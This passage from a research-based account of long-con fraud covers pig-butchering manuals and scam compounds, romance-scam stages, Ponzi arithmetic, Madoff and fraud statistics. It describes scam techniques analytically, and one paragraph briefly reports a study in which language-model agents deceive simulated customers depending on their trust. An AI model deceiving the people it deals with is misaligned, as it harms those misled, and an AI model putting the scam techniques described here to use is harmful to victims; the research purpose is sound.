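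Experiments on the slower techniques of influence provide the least evidence about long frauds. Freedman and Fraser's second experiment involved two short contacts about two weeks apart, whereas Hanes's deceiver had more than six months.

### Do the levers explain fraud?

Persuasion principles such as authority, urgency, scarcity and reciprocity partly explain why scams work. Controlled experiments show that some of them can cause more people to agree to a request. But an honest charity appeal may use all six of Cialdini's principles, and Stajano and Wilson concede that practically every scam involves their deception principle. A list of principles that fits nearly every scam, successful or not, cannot explain why one works and another fails.

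It also leaves out the false evidence. Without the blackboard, the telegrams and the bundles of cash, the Denver victim would have had only a likeable friend with a stock tip, and he might well have kept his money. The levers help explain why he agreed to each next step, which looked sensible partly because of the false evidence.

The Office of Fair Trading researchers suspected that scammers copy earlier scams and vary the elements by trial and error until a combination convinces people. If so, scammers need little insight into psychology, only many attempts and a record of which ones made money.

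## Pig-butchering scams: building trust over weeks, then taking the money

Some pig-butchering gangs have written down what they think works. *Fake it till you make it* (Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer, 2026) analyses 26 leaked training manuals found on public Telegram channels. The shortest are three to five pages long and the longest more than 200. Nobody knows who wrote them, though the detail suggests experienced scammers or managers. The writers call victims "clients" and the fake trading platforms "products".

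A manual shows what a gang wants its workers to do, which may differ from what they do. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of human trafficking, and 30 were more senior people such as team leaders, compound managers and money launderers. The researchers call the fraud "romance baiting" because they find it dehumanizing to compare victims to pigs. Their account largely matches the manuals on the order of events.

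Pig butchering began in China in the early 2010s and spread to Western countries after 2018. In 2025, Americans filed 61,559 complaints with the FBI about cryptocurrency investment fraud and reported losing $7.2 billion, or about $117,000 per complaint. Complaints rose 48% from the previous year and losses rose 25%. The count appears to include every investment complaint that involved cryptocurrency, so some of these cases probably didn't involve an online friendship or romance.

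### From a stray message to a private chat

The first message usually looks like a mistake or a chance meeting. A worker texts a "wrong number", or starts chatting on a dating app under a false name. The manual writers call creating this false person "packaging". They want the character to be rich but modest, kind to relatives and generous to charity. They warn workers against photographs that look too polished, and tell them to let the victim infer the character's wealth from a story rather than boast about a salary.

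One survivor of a scam compound in Myawaddy, Myanmar, told Gressel and colleagues about posing as a successful woman in her 30s who worked in the beauty industry. The gang chose that industry because most men would not ask much about it. The job also made the woman seem financially independent, and so not after anyone's money.

The worker then screens the contact to find out whether the person is worth pursuing. A Malaysian held in another Myawaddy compound had to learn each contact's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations, and the team then decided whether to continue. Workers drop people who have little money, seldom reply or keep expressing doubts. The screening questions sound like small talk, as the roper's did in Denver.

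Workers encourage promising contacts to move to an encrypted messaging app, supposedly for privacy. This takes the conversation off the dating site or social network, where staff or software might have detected the fraud, and begins to isolate the victim.

### Weeks of attention, then a mention of investing

The worker talks to the victim every day for weeks or months, asking how the day went, remembering birthdays, claiming to share the victim's interests and confiding invented troubles. Some manuals include talk about the house and children the couple might have. If the victim wants to see a face, the gang can sometimes arrange a short video call with a stand-in or a deepfake. Some scammers pose as friends, mentors or business contacts instead of romantic partners, and the FBI describes investment groups whose supposed insiders offer guidance on trading.

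The worker brings up investing gradually. The worker claims some financial experience, or says that a relative has it, and watches how the victim reacts. The worker may also ask for a small gift to see whether the victim will comply. If the victim seems interested in investing, the worker offers to teach them.

The worker is now both partner and financial mentor. Many people would hesitate to send a large sum to someone they had never met, but the victim believes the money is going into their own account, with advice from someone who cares about them and is already rich.

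### The platform, the withdrawal and the fees

The account is on a website or app that the gang controls, so the gang can make it show any price or profit. A team leader told a Chinese trafficking victim held in Sihanoukville, Cambodia, that a replica trading site cost a little over $200 on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and came in laptop, tablet and phone versions.

After a small deposit and an apparent profit, the gang often lets the victim withdraw some real money as the convincer. Acharya and Holz (2024), in *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams*, describe early withdrawals as a way of making the investment credible. They studied victims' stories from social media, abuse databases and news reports, and put the combined losses at over $521 million. A successful withdrawal isn't essential, though, since Shan Hanes kept paying without ever managing to withdraw anything.

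Scammers then press the victim to invest more. Some manuals have the worker describe inside information as rare and urgent, and tell a story about a friend who made too little because her deposit was too small. The FBI reports that scammers also offer victims loans, which encourage larger investments.

When the victim tries to withdraw a large sum, the scammers demand taxes or fees, freeze the account or claim there is a system error. Some gangs instead make the account show a disastrous loss, so that the victim blames the market. Eventually the scammers disappear. Others may then offer to recover the victim's money, which is usually another fraud.

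### A worked example

The figures below are invented, but the order of events follows the accounts above. The last column shows the victim's actual loss at each point, which the victim cannot see.

| Event | Victim pays | Victim gets back | Balance on screen | Real loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First deposit | $1,000 | – | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| App shows a $200 profit | – | – | $1,200 | $1,000 |
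| Permitted withdrawal | – | $300 | $900 | $700 |
| Second deposit | $10,000 | – | $10,900 | $10,700 |
| App shows a $5,800 profit | – | – | $16,700 | $10,700 |
| Third deposit, from savings and a loan | $50,000 | – | $66,700 | $60,700 |
| App shows a $74,000 profit | – | – | $140,700 | $60,700 |
| "Tax" of 20% on the profits | $16,000 | – | $140,700 | $76,700 |
| "Release fee" | $5,000 | – | $140,700 | $81,700 |
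| Platform goes offline | – | – | – | $81,700 |

The gang takes in $82,000 and pays out $300. The $300 comes from the victim's first deposit, so the gang risks none of its own money. The withdrawal is evidence that the platform will pay $300, but the victim takes it as evidence that the platform will pay whatever balance the screen shows. Only a large withdrawal would test that, and someone whose balance is growing quickly has little reason to try one.

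The "tax" should make the victim suspicious, because a genuine exchange could deduct a charge from the balance. The gang has to ask for new money because there is no balance. But paying can look sensible even to a victim who has serious doubts and only half believes in the account. If $16,000 would release $140,700, paying is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above about 11%. For the $5,000 fee, the chance need only be above 4%.

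### Whitty's stages of the romance scam

Online romance scams were common before pig butchering reached the West. The psychologist Monica Whitty interviewed 20 victims, usually for three to five hours each. Sixteen of them had lost between £300 and £240,000, and the false relationships had lasted from a couple of months to three years. In *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, Whitty (2013) divided the victims' accounts into seven stages. The table sets these stages beside their nearest equivalents in pig butchering.

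| Whitty's stage | In a romance scam | In pig butchering |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Motive | The victim hopes to find an ideal partner | The victim may want a partner, a friend or a good investment |
| 2. Ideal profile | Stolen photographs and an attractive life story | The "packaged" character |
| 3. Grooming | Constant contact, sometimes ending in a request for a gift | Constant contact, with talk of investing |
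| 4. Sting | A request for money, often in a sudden crisis | An invitation to use the platform |
| 5. Continuation | More crises or more small requests | Larger deposits, then invented fees |
| 6. Sexual abuse | In a few cases, pressure to perform on a webcam | Not part of the usual sequence |
| 7. Re-victimisation | The same scammer or a new one returns with another story | Offers to recover the lost money |

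The largest difference is in the sting. Whitty's scammers asked for help. In a typical story, the victim paid for a flight so the couple could finally meet, then heard that the loved one had been in a car accident on the way to the airport and needed money for hospital bills. The victims mainly wanted the relationship. In pig butchering, the loved one seems to need nothing, and the victim expects to profit. This probably raises the amount at stake, because people will borrow to invest sums they would not give away.

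Whitty's stages can also repeat. If a victim refused to pay, the scammer went back to grooming and tried again later, or asked for less. One man was asked for about £2,000 for an airfare and sent half because he could not afford the rest. Once the victim was ready, the sting could be very fast. One woman sent more than £90,000 over a weekend after about a month of contact.

One of Whitty's interviews may help explain why scammers wait so long. A man who had lost no money broke off contact with one scammer after two weeks, when the scammer claimed to be on a business trip to Nigeria and asked for money. During the interview it became clear that another scammer, who claimed to live in Romania, was still deceiving him. That scammer had waited over a year before asking for anything, and the man believed the relationship was real. Whitty concluded that knowing about the scam does not always explain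 why people escape it, and that a more skilful groomer is more likely to deceive a victim. The case fits her conclusion but can't prove it, because a request for money from Nigeria is also a well-known warning sign.

Her victims often asked for proof, and received boarding passes and official-looking letters. This fits the view that many victims reason from false evidence. However, they also explained away signs that something was wrong, such as an American general supposedly flying from Iraq to Amsterdam on a Nigerian airline.

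Lazarus, Whittaker and colleagues report in *What do we know about online romance fraud studies?* that Whitty's model was the most widely used in studies of romance fraud published between 2000 and 2021. They also point out its limitations. Whitty relied on the memories of 20 people, all but one of them living in Britain. As victims, they could describe only what they had seen, not how many people had written their messages or whether those people had chosen the work.

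### The compound as a workplace

A scam compound is a guarded site where many workers, often trafficked, run online frauds under quotas. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), cites estimates that at least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in scam operations. That figure includes managers and professional criminals as well as captives, but OHCHR says gangs deceived most of these workers about the job, the conditions or both. Some gangs also bought and sold workers. Survivors described compounds of more than 500 acres, with armed guards, barbed wire on the walls, and supermarkets, restaurants and casinos inside.

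Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of a gang in Myanmar, with about 300 staff, using floor plans sketched by trafficking survivors and staffing figures confirmed by personnel staff. About 260 of the staff (87%) made first contact with victims and won their trust. The other 40 or so took the money, laundered it, ran the technology and managed everyone else. Other gangs may divide the work differently.

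The compounds resemble ordinary call centres in many ways, with personnel departments, training courses and quotas. One Malaysian worker recalled scripts that "we just had to copy and paste", along with extensive training in how to give a target "emotional value" and how to use a personality test. Team leaders revise the scripts and supervise the workers. But workers who miss their quotas face violence, and the compounds keep workers in debt with inflated charges for amenities, which on one insider's bill included "breathing seaside air".

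Once workers have won a victim's trust, they must hand the conversation to senior staff, who introduce the trading platform and take the money. The victim presumably sees the same name and photograph as before.

Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, from southern India, was trafficked to Myanmar and worked in one of these centres. He posed as Ella, a 28-year-old woman from Singapore, and had four days to make each target fall in love with her, according to Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry*. "Everyone is a robot there," he said. On a typical shift, he chatted with more than 100 people through dozens of profiles while supervisors with electric batons walked among the desks.

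Records that Koorimannil smuggled out indicate that he targeted about 50,000 people in a month. At 100 conversations a shift, he could have chatted with only about 3,000 people, even if he worked every day and never spoke to anyone twice, so most of the 50,000 probably got little more than an opening message. He also used software built on AI models, so his output does not show what one person could do unaided.

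Four days is much shorter than the weeks or months other workers described. It may sometimes be enough, since one of the victims Whitty studied said she had fallen in love in less than two weeks. The deadline shows what the gang demanded, but neither it nor the number of targets shows how many people fell in love with Ella, or how many of them paid.

### How much of the fraud a novice can do

The argument from precedent depends partly on whether the fraud can be taught to people without rare talent. The compounds are strong evidence that its early stages can be. Many of their workers had no experience of fraud and did not choose to commit it. Gressel and colleagues found that scripts and standard training let new workers start quickly and made the gang less dependent on workers' social skills. The gangs would be very unlikely to keep housing, guarding and training so many people if their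 conversations rarely led to money.

The routine also makes the job easier than it sounds. Screening removes people who seem poor or skeptical, so a novice doesn't have to win over everyone. Workers who run out of things to say can use a script, and the platform later provides evidence for their claims. Even a clumsy worker may therefore succeed often enough for the gang, though nobody has published figures on how often individual workers succeed or how novices compare with experienced staff.

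The evidence is weaker for the stage at which the victim pays. All 145 insiders said that senior specialists handled it. Gressel and colleagues explain that this stage is short, that one mistake can waste weeks of work, and that the scammer has to improvise and respond to the victim's emotions. If so, the gangs think this stage takes unusual skill. They may also simply not trust captives, who have good reason to warn the victim or steal the money. In the worked example, the novice would probably have left the conversation before the first $1,000 deposit.

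Even so, some of the manuals cover the whole fraud, including how to persuade a victim to open an account and how to make a larger deposit seem urgent. Their writers evidently thought they could teach at least part of the final stage too.

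## Ponzi schemes and affinity fraud: keeping trust for years

A Ponzi scheme has to keep paying its victims, sometimes for many years, whereas a pig-butchering gang stops once a victim asks for a large withdrawal. The promoter of a Ponzi scheme claims to invest people's money but uses newer investors' money to pay existing investors their "returns". The name comes from Charles Ponzi, whose Boston scheme collapsed in 1920. Such schemes are still common. The lawyer Kathy Bazoian Phelps (2026) counted at least seven new ones in a single month in *April 2026 Ponzi Scheme Roundup*.

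Like a Ponzi scheme, a pyramid scheme pays older members with newer members' money, but its members must recruit others to get paid. Investors in a Ponzi scheme see no need to recruit, because they think the profits come from trading or property. An ordinary failing fund makes real investments that lose money, and tells its investors so. It becomes a Ponzi scheme if the manager hides the losses and pays departing investors with newcomers' money. But Marie Springer, who sorted Ponzi schemes into types, found that most were frauds from the start.

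### The arithmetic of survival

Artzrouni (2009), in *The mathematics of Ponzi schemes*, describes a scheme with four rates: the return the promoter promises, the return the money really earns, the growth of new deposits, and the share of their balances that investors withdraw. In a simplified form, two sums change each year:

- Total on investors' statements = last year's total + new deposits + promised return − withdrawals
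- Cash in the fund = last year's cash + new deposits + real return − withdrawals

Investors can't see the fund's cash, so they decide how much to withdraw by looking at their statements. Withdrawals therefore grow with the promised returns, even if the fund earns nothing.

In the invented example below, the promoter promises 20% a year, earns nothing and steals nothing. Investors deposit $10 million at the start of each year and withdraw 20% of the balance shown on their statements at the end.

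| Year | New deposits ($m) | Withdrawals ($m) | Left on statements ($m) | Cash left ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.4 | 9.6 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 10 | 4.7 | 18.8 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10 | 6.9 | 27.7 | 16.0 |
| 4 | 10 | 9.0 | 36.2 | 16.9 |
| 5 | 10 | 11.1 | 44.3 | 15.9 |
| 6 | 10 | 13.0 | 52.1 | 12.8 |
| 7 | 10 | 14.9 | 59.7 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 10 | 16.7 | 66.9 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 10 | 18.4 requested | – | 7.2 short |

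The fund's cash starts to fall in year 5, but investors notice nothing until year 9. By the end of year 8, the first investors have withdrawn about $1.67 for every dollar they put in and their statements still show a healthy balance, so they could sincerely recommend the fund to a friend.

A loss of confidence would end the scheme sooner. If investors tried to withdraw 40% of their balances in year 6 instead of 20%, they would request $26.1 million, but the fund would have only $25.9 million.

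Faster recruitment would keep the scheme going. If new deposits grew by 30% a year, withdrawals would never overtake them, but in year 20 the promoter would have to raise about $1.5 billion of new money. In Artzrouni's model, a scheme can survive as long as deposits keep growing faster than the promised return, provided that the initial deposits are not too large. If deposits grow more slowly, the scheme collapses unless the promoter subsidises it. For example, if a promoter took in $1 million a year, promised 15% and earned 4%, and investors withdrew 12% of their balances a year, the promoter would have to put in at least $275 million of their own money. Artzrouni calls this a "philanthropic Ponzi scheme". In the model in *From Ponzi Schemes to Benign Investment Dynamics* (2026), which treats investors as a population that grows and shrinks, classical Ponzi schemes always collapse.

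When investors leave their money in, the promoter's cash lasts longer, but the balances they may later ask for grow faster.

Artzrouni fitted the model to Ponzi's own scheme, which promised to double investors' money in 90 days by trading international postal coupons. Ponzi took in about $10 million in seven months, including $200,000 on the last day. In the model, he by then owed $12 million and had $7.8 million, and he would have run out of money about nine months later if deposits had stayed at $200,000 a day. These figures are approximate because Artzrouni had to infer the withdrawal rate from what Ponzi still owed.

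A lower promise buys time. At Ponzi's rate, a balance doubles every 90 days, whereas at 10% a year it takes about seven years.

### Affinity fraud

In an affinity fraud, the fraudster uses membership of a church, ethnic group, profession or other community to win its members' trust. People in such groups often know one another well, and a recommendation from a fellow member usually deserves some weight. But if each member relies on the others, perhaps nobody has checked where the money goes.

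The Denver gang had to employ accomplices to play contented investors. In a Ponzi scheme, real investors provide this social proof without being hired. They tell the truth about the payments they received but are wrong about where the money came from.

Regular payments work like a repeated convincer. Caixin's *How a Ponzi Scheme Fleeced China's Elderly* (2026) describes Li Chunlin, a 69-year-old retiree who had invested with a company in Dalian. A warm young saleswoman, whom the company called a "little steward", phoned him for days. She had never missed an interest payment, and in August 2023 he sent another 650,000 yuan, about $96,000.

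Using police records from another Chinese scheme, Huang, Li and colleagues (2021) found that women and older people were more likely to have joined through other women or older people. Ville Rantala (2019) found that a small share of investors did most of the recruiting in WinCapita, a Finnish scheme that people could join only with a sponsor's invitation. People also put in more money if their sponsor was older, richer or better educated, though none of those qualities was evidence that the investments existed.

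### Who loses money, and how long schemes last

*Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?* (Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2015) provides the largest body of evidence on American schemes. It covers 376 cases that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US investment regulator, prosecuted between 1988 and 2012. The median scheme had 150 investors, raised $14.7 million and lasted 3.1 years. A few schemes lasted much longer, which brought the mean to 4.3 years. Half of the schemes promised at least 12% a year, and some promised far more.

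The SEC's documents mentioned elderly victims in 17% of cases, family and friends in 11%, a shared religion in 10% and a shared ethnic background in 7%. These figures are probably too low, since the SEC was not required to record such ties.

Schemes tended to last about 20% longer for each additional kind of affinity link, and about 35% longer if they targeted the elderly, after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Schemes that advertised through mass media were about 40% shorter. The researchers suggest this is because strangers are harder to win over and the authorities can see the advertisements too. But all the factors they measured explained only about 13% of the variation in duration.

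The evidence that Ponzi schemes are more common in states where people trust strangers is weaker. In the study's main analysis, chance alone would produce a link at least that strong about 13% of the time.

Of the schemes whose operators the researchers could count, 57% had just one, so a single person could keep the trust of a group that size for years. The Myanmar gang that Gressel and colleagues mapped needed about 260 people to chat with its victims. The comparison is rough, since the gang was always looking for new victims. Still, a Ponzi promoter can give everyone the same story and the same kind of false statement, and leave much of the personal persuasion to investors. Some of that persuasion is paid for or insincere, however. In 27% of the cases the promoter used recruiters on commission, and schemes that paid for recruits raised about 60% more money.

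Trust also gives a fraudster time. Yin and Wen (2026) present a model in which trust attracts fraud when it delays verification. In the scheme shown in the table above, an investor who insisted on seeing the fund's cash in year 2 could have exposed the fraud while the fund still held $12.9 million, but by year 8 almost nothing was left.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) assumes a similar link between trust and checking. Its language model agents deal with simulated customers, whose level of trust affects how readily they check what they are told. A customer who catches a lie loses more trust if their trust was high, and honest dealings restore it only gradually. The researchers chose these rules, so the rules are not findings about how people behave.

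### Madoff

Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme. He was a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange and owned a respected brokerage firm. He also managed money, first for family and friends and later for wealthy people and charities. Many of these later clients were Jewish, as he was. Early clients grew rich and told others. He said his fund was almost full, which made a place in it look like a privilege.

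From the early 1990s, Madoff claimed to buy shares along with options that limited both gains and losses. This is a real strategy that can make returns smoother, but within those limits the returns should still rise and fall with the market, and Madoff's hardly did. Carole Bernard and Phelim Boyle (2009) calculated that his reported returns were only slightly higher than the market's, but almost seven times better relative to the risk taken. Investors who would have dismissed Ponzi's offer could find Madoff's sensible, even cautious.

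Other investment firms collected money for Madoff through "feeder" funds and earned high fees. By 2008 there were 15 of these funds, so an investor might believe that professionals had already checked him. But Madoff kept custody of the assets, his own firm calculated the returns, and a tiny accounting firm approved the books without auditing them. As in the big store, the sources that seemed to confirm one another depended on the same fraudster.

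Harry Markopolos, a financial fraud investigator, first warned the SEC about Madoff in 2000. He later told Congress that the agency could have stopped Madoff then "at under $7 billion", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmaker says SEC hindering House's Madoff probe*. In 2005 he sent the SEC a report titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund Is a Fraud", which listed 29 "red flags" (The Washington Times, 2009). He had worked out from the numbers that the returns were not believable, without needing a confession from anyone inside the firm.

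The SEC examined and investigated Madoff's firm but missed the fraud. Its inspector general concluded that the agency had received "more than ample information" and found no evidence that an improper connection with Madoff had influenced the staff, according to beSpacific's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*. Markopolos blamed a lack of financial expertise. Madoff's reputation probably mattered too, because it intimidated the examiners, who were often young.

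In the 2008 financial crisis, frightened investors asked for their money back, and the fund ran out of cash. Madoff confessed to his family, and one of his sons turned him in. Police arrested him on 11 December, and a judge later sentenced him to 150 years in prison. Estimates of the loss range from $10 billion to $17 billion, well below the $50 billion in the first criminal complaint. The figures differ partly because some include profits that never existed. About half of his clients may have lost nothing.

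### Outside shocks and detection

Madoff's scheme survived eight years of explicit warnings and then fell within months of a market crash. Ponzi schemes in Deason and colleagues' data also tended to end in quarters when share prices did badly, though the correlation was modest (−0.28). Ten or more schemes ended in only four of the quarters, all in 2008 or 2009.

A crash can expose a fraud because investors may want their money back, or because regulators may get larger budgets and look harder. The researchers dated the end of each scheme by the SEC's first court filing, so their data cannot show whether investors' demands or regulators' scrutiny came first. Their sample also leaves out schemes that the SEC never prosecuted. Outside shocks plausibly end more schemes than detection does, but nobody has shown this with a direct count.

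Pellizzari and Parpinel (2026), in *Rephrasing Illusions*, used a computer simulation of Madoff's scheme to try to separate the effects of economic shocks and whistleblowing. Simulated investors withdrew their money when bad economic news made them lose trust. A character named Markopolos quickly convinced any investor he met to leave. He made the scheme fail sooner, but bad news and mass withdrawals mattered more. This gives some support to the importance of shocks, but the simulated Markopolos had the harder job of persuading investors one at a time, whereas the real one wrote to a regulator that could have shut the fund down.

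### What Madoff's investors' neighbours did

The fraud also made people distrust advisers who had nothing to do with it. In *Trust Busting*, Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018) used the addresses of more than 10,000 victims to compare places with many victims and places with few, before and after the arrest. They estimate that clients withdrew an extra $363 billion from investment advisers because they had lost trust. The direct victims' losses could explain less than 5% of this. Advisers with clients in the more affected areas were over 40% more likely to close, and deposits at bank branches in postal districts with more victims rose by about 4% more than expected. They found no sign that the money had returned after four years.

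The financial crisis happened at the same time, so some of these people might have moved their savings anyway. But the effect remained when the researchers compared areas with similar wealth, age and religious composition, and allowed for local house prices.

The withdrawals were concentrated in areas with large Jewish populations, and the effect on bank deposits faded within about ten miles. Because news of the fraud was national, this pattern suggests that distrust spread largely through personal contacts, much as the recommendations had. Advisers who also offered services such as financial planning lost less money. Their clients may have trusted them more because they knew them better, but a friendly adviser, like the one Li Chunlin had, is not proof that the investments exist.

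## Who is deceived, and how often

People who ask how often fraud works may want to know how many people reply to a scammer, how many of those pay, how many people in a population become victims, or how much each victim loses. A scam may take very little from each of millions of victims or ruin the few people who answer it.

### Four different rates

In *Spamalytics*, Chris Kanich and colleagues (2008) took over part of a criminal network that was advertising an online pharmacy by email, and pointed the links to a harmless copy of the shop. About 350 million emails produced 10,522 visits, or one visit per 33,000 emails. Mail servers accepted only about 83 million of the emails, so the rate was closer to one visit per 7,900 delivered emails, and nobody knows how many people saw them. By contrast, more than 9% of recipients replied to the imitation prize letters in the Office of Fair Trading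 experiment, though they only had to return a questionnaire. A rate per contact also doesn't show how many contacts each person receives.

*Payments per reply.* Of the visitors to the copied pharmacy, 28 tried to buy anything, about 0.3%. The rate is much higher in *Exposed to Scams* (2019), a survey of about 1,400 people who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organisation. Of these people, 47% had not engaged with the scammer, 30% had engaged but lost nothing, and 23% had lost money, so about 43% of those who engaged lost money. That figure is probably too high for scams in general, because someone who answers one message and then loses interest has little reason to report it.

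The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, also collects reports from people who lost nothing. According to *Five Fraud Stats From 2025*, 51% of complaints from people aged 19 and under listed a loss, compared with 21% of those from people aged 80 and over. Older people report far more scams that they saw through, according to the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), and those reports lower their percentage. The gap therefore doesn't show that teenagers are more than twice as easy to deceive.

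The best figures for the share of people who fall victim to fraud come from surveys, because most victims never file a complaint. Survey results depend heavily on which frauds are included. In the FTC's 2017 survey, about 16% of American adults had been victims of at least one fraud on its list in the past year. But the median loss was $100, and the list included frauds such as the sale of worthless weight-loss products. Few of these victims had been through a long con like the one Shan Hanes fell for on WhatsApp.

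The average loss per victim is misleading because a few people lose very large sums. Americans aged 60 and over who reported a loss to the FTC in 2024 had a median loss of $900 but an average loss of about $22,000 (nearly $2.4 billion across 109,580 reports). Losses above $100,000 made up 5% of these reports and 68% of the money lost.

The average loss also depends on the source. Victims who reported romance fraud to British police in 2025 lost £9,500 on average, according to Report Fraud's *Romance fraud costs UK victims £102 million as cases rise sharply*. Victims who banked with Lloyds Banking Group lost an average of £4,078 in the year to August 2026. One possible reason is that people mainly report larger losses to the police.

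### Why some scammers send implausible messages

Herley (2012) argued in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that an implausible story can be more profitable than a believable one because it puts off people who would never pay. Of the scam emails in one online catalogue, 51% mentioned Nigeria, a country many people already associated with such scams, and another 34% mentioned some other West African country.

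The first email costs almost nothing to send, but every reply starts a correspondence that takes work. Herley calls a person "viable" if pursuing them would end in a profit. Suppose that a share *d* of the population is viable, that each viable person brings a net gain *G*, and that each person pursued in vain costs *C*. The scammer can't see who is viable, but some people look like better prospects than others, and he pursues everyone above some cutoff. Let *TP* (true positives) be the share of viable people he pursues, and *FP* (false positives) the share of non-viable people he pursues. In a population of *N*:

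Expected profit = *N* × [*d* × *TP* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *FP* × *C*]

Lowering the cutoff raises both *TP* and *FP*. On a graph of *TP* against *FP*, the curve is steep at first, because the scammer starts with the likeliest people, and then flattens. If he lowers the cutoff slightly, he gains *N* × *d* × *G* times the increase in *TP* and loses *N* × (1 − *d*) × *C* times the increase in *FP*. He should keep going until the two are equal, which happens where:

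Slope of the curve = ((1 − *d*) / *d*) × (*C* / *G*)

When viable people are rarer, the slope has to be steeper, and the scammer has to be choosier.

In Herley's example, the gain is nine times the cost, and a viable person looks more promising than a non-viable one 90% of the time. The table applies his percentages to 100,000 people, with an invented gain of $900 and cost of $100.

| | 10% viable, best cutoff | 1% viable, same cutoff | 1% viable, best cutoff |
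|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Viable people pursued | 8,180 of 10,000 | 818 of 1,000 | 340 of 1,000 |
| Others pursued | 16,380 of 90,000 | 18,018 of 99,000 | 1,287 of 99,000 |
| Profit or loss | $5.7 million profit | $1.1 million loss | $177,000 profit |

When only 1% of people are viable, the formula gives a slope of (0.99 / 0.01) × (1 / 9) = 11. At that point, lowering the cutoff slightly would add about nine useless conversations for each extra victim, and those would cost $900, as much as the victim would bring in. The scammer makes the most money by leaving about two-thirds of the viable people alone.

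Email scammers do most of this screening through the wording of the first message. Most people find a story about stolen millions in West Africa absurd and delete the email. Herley accepts that a more believable email would attract more replies, including some from people who would eventually pay. But it would also attract many people who would take up the scammer's time with a week of correspondence before working out the truth.

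This shows that an implausible message could pay, but not that scammers chose it for this reason. Herley did not compare the profits from plausible and implausible emails. Scammers may have copied old letters that had made money. The catalogue may also be a biased sample, since people are more likely to recognise and submit a ridiculous scam email than a convincing one.

Pig-butchering gangs seem to do the opposite, because a text to a "wrong number" is plausible. This may still fit the model, since the gangs screen people in the first few conversations instead and stand to gain far more from each victim. Under Herley's assumptions, pursuing everyone is profitable if *d* is greater than *C* / (*G* + *C*). A gang that spent $50 on each conversation and gained $50,000 from each victim could profit from talking to everybody if more than about one person in 1,000 would pay. Making conversation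 cheaper, for example by having a machine do it, would lower that threshold.

A lone scammer may run out of money before finding a victim. If one pursuit in 1,000 succeeds and each costs $20, a scammer with $10,000 can fund 500 pursuits and has about a 60% chance of failing at all of them. A compound with hundreds of workers can survive a much longer run of failures.

Screening can also continue throughout a conversation. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models a scammer who reassesses after each reply whether the other person is a real victim. He drops real victims if he is too cautious, but if he is too hasty he reveals his bank details to someone pretending to be a victim.

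### Victims who never complain

David Burnes and colleagues (2017) pooled 12 American studies with about 41,700 older participants and estimated that 5.4% of older adults fall victim to fraud each year. Studies that described specific frauds found a higher rate (7.1%) than studies that asked one general question (3.6%), probably because the descriptions helped people recall incidents they had forgotten or hadn't thought of as fraud. The pooled estimate covers only people who live in the community and have no serious cognitive impairment, so it leaves out some of the people who may be most at risk.

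The reported rate is much lower for romance fraud alone. The British police received 10,784 reports in 2025, or about one for every 5,000 adults. According to the consumer group Which?, the National Crime Agency estimates that only 14% of fraud cases are reported. If that held for romance fraud, the true figure would be closer to one adult in 700, and it may well be higher, because victims are often embarrassed. Reports rose 29% in a year, but the police think growing confidence in reporting may explain part of the increase.

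The FTC has estimated that Americans lost as much as $195.9 billion to fraud in 2024, about 15 times what they reported. The estimate relies on the economist Devesh Raval (2020), who compared customer records from nine FTC cases with the complaints agencies had received. On average, 2.0% of victims had complained in cases where the average loss was below $1,000, and 6.7% in cases where it was higher. The FTC divided reported losses by these rates. It also made a very cautious estimate, which assumes that everyone who loses $10,000 or more reports it.

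| Size of loss | Reported, 2024 | High estimate | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $0.15 billion | $7.7 billion (2.0% reported) | $7.7 billion (2.0% reported) |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $0.79 billion | $11.8 billion (6.7% reported) | $11.8 billion (6.7% reported) |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | about $176 billion (6.7% reported) | $11.8 billion (100% reported) |
| FTC's total | $12.8 billion | $195.9 billion | $31.3 billion |

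About 90% of the high estimate therefore comes from applying the 6.7% rate to losses of at least $10,000. None of the nine cases had an average loss that large, so the rate is a guess for the losses that make up most of the estimate. The cautious estimate is surely too low, because some people who lose their savings tell nobody. The FTC is open about this uncertainty, but people repeat the higher number more often. In *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), its testimony to Congress, the FTC said that losses "could be as high as" $195.9 billion and left out the lower figure.

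The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates 2025 losses at about seven times the amount reported to the FBI, which amounts to assuming that people report about 14% of what they lose. The estimate starts from different complaints and includes online crimes other than scams, so it is not a second measurement of the same thing.

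### Are victims old, lonely and naive?

Older people lose the most money. Americans aged 60 and over filed about 201,000 complaints with the FBI in 2025 and reported 37% of all losses, according to CyberScoop. Their losses totaled $7.7 billion, compared with $4.6 billion for people in their 30s and 40s, according to AARP's *New FBI Report*. Their average loss was about $38,500 per complaint. For people under 20, the FBI figures work out at about $2,100.

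But older people are not clearly easier to deceive. They make up roughly a quarter of the American population and filed about a fifth of the complaints, although not everyone who complains gives an age. Fox News noted that people in their 30s and 40s together filed more. In the FTC's data, adjusted for the size of each age group, people over 60 were less likely than younger adults to report losing money to fraud, but nearly twice as likely to report losing more than $100,000. They probably lose more partly because they have more savings.

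Age differences in reported losses also vary by type of fraud. People over 60 were five times as likely as younger adults to report losing money to a technical support scam, nearly three times as likely for prize and lottery scams, and 39% more likely for romance scams. They were less likely to report losing money to investment, job or online shopping scams.

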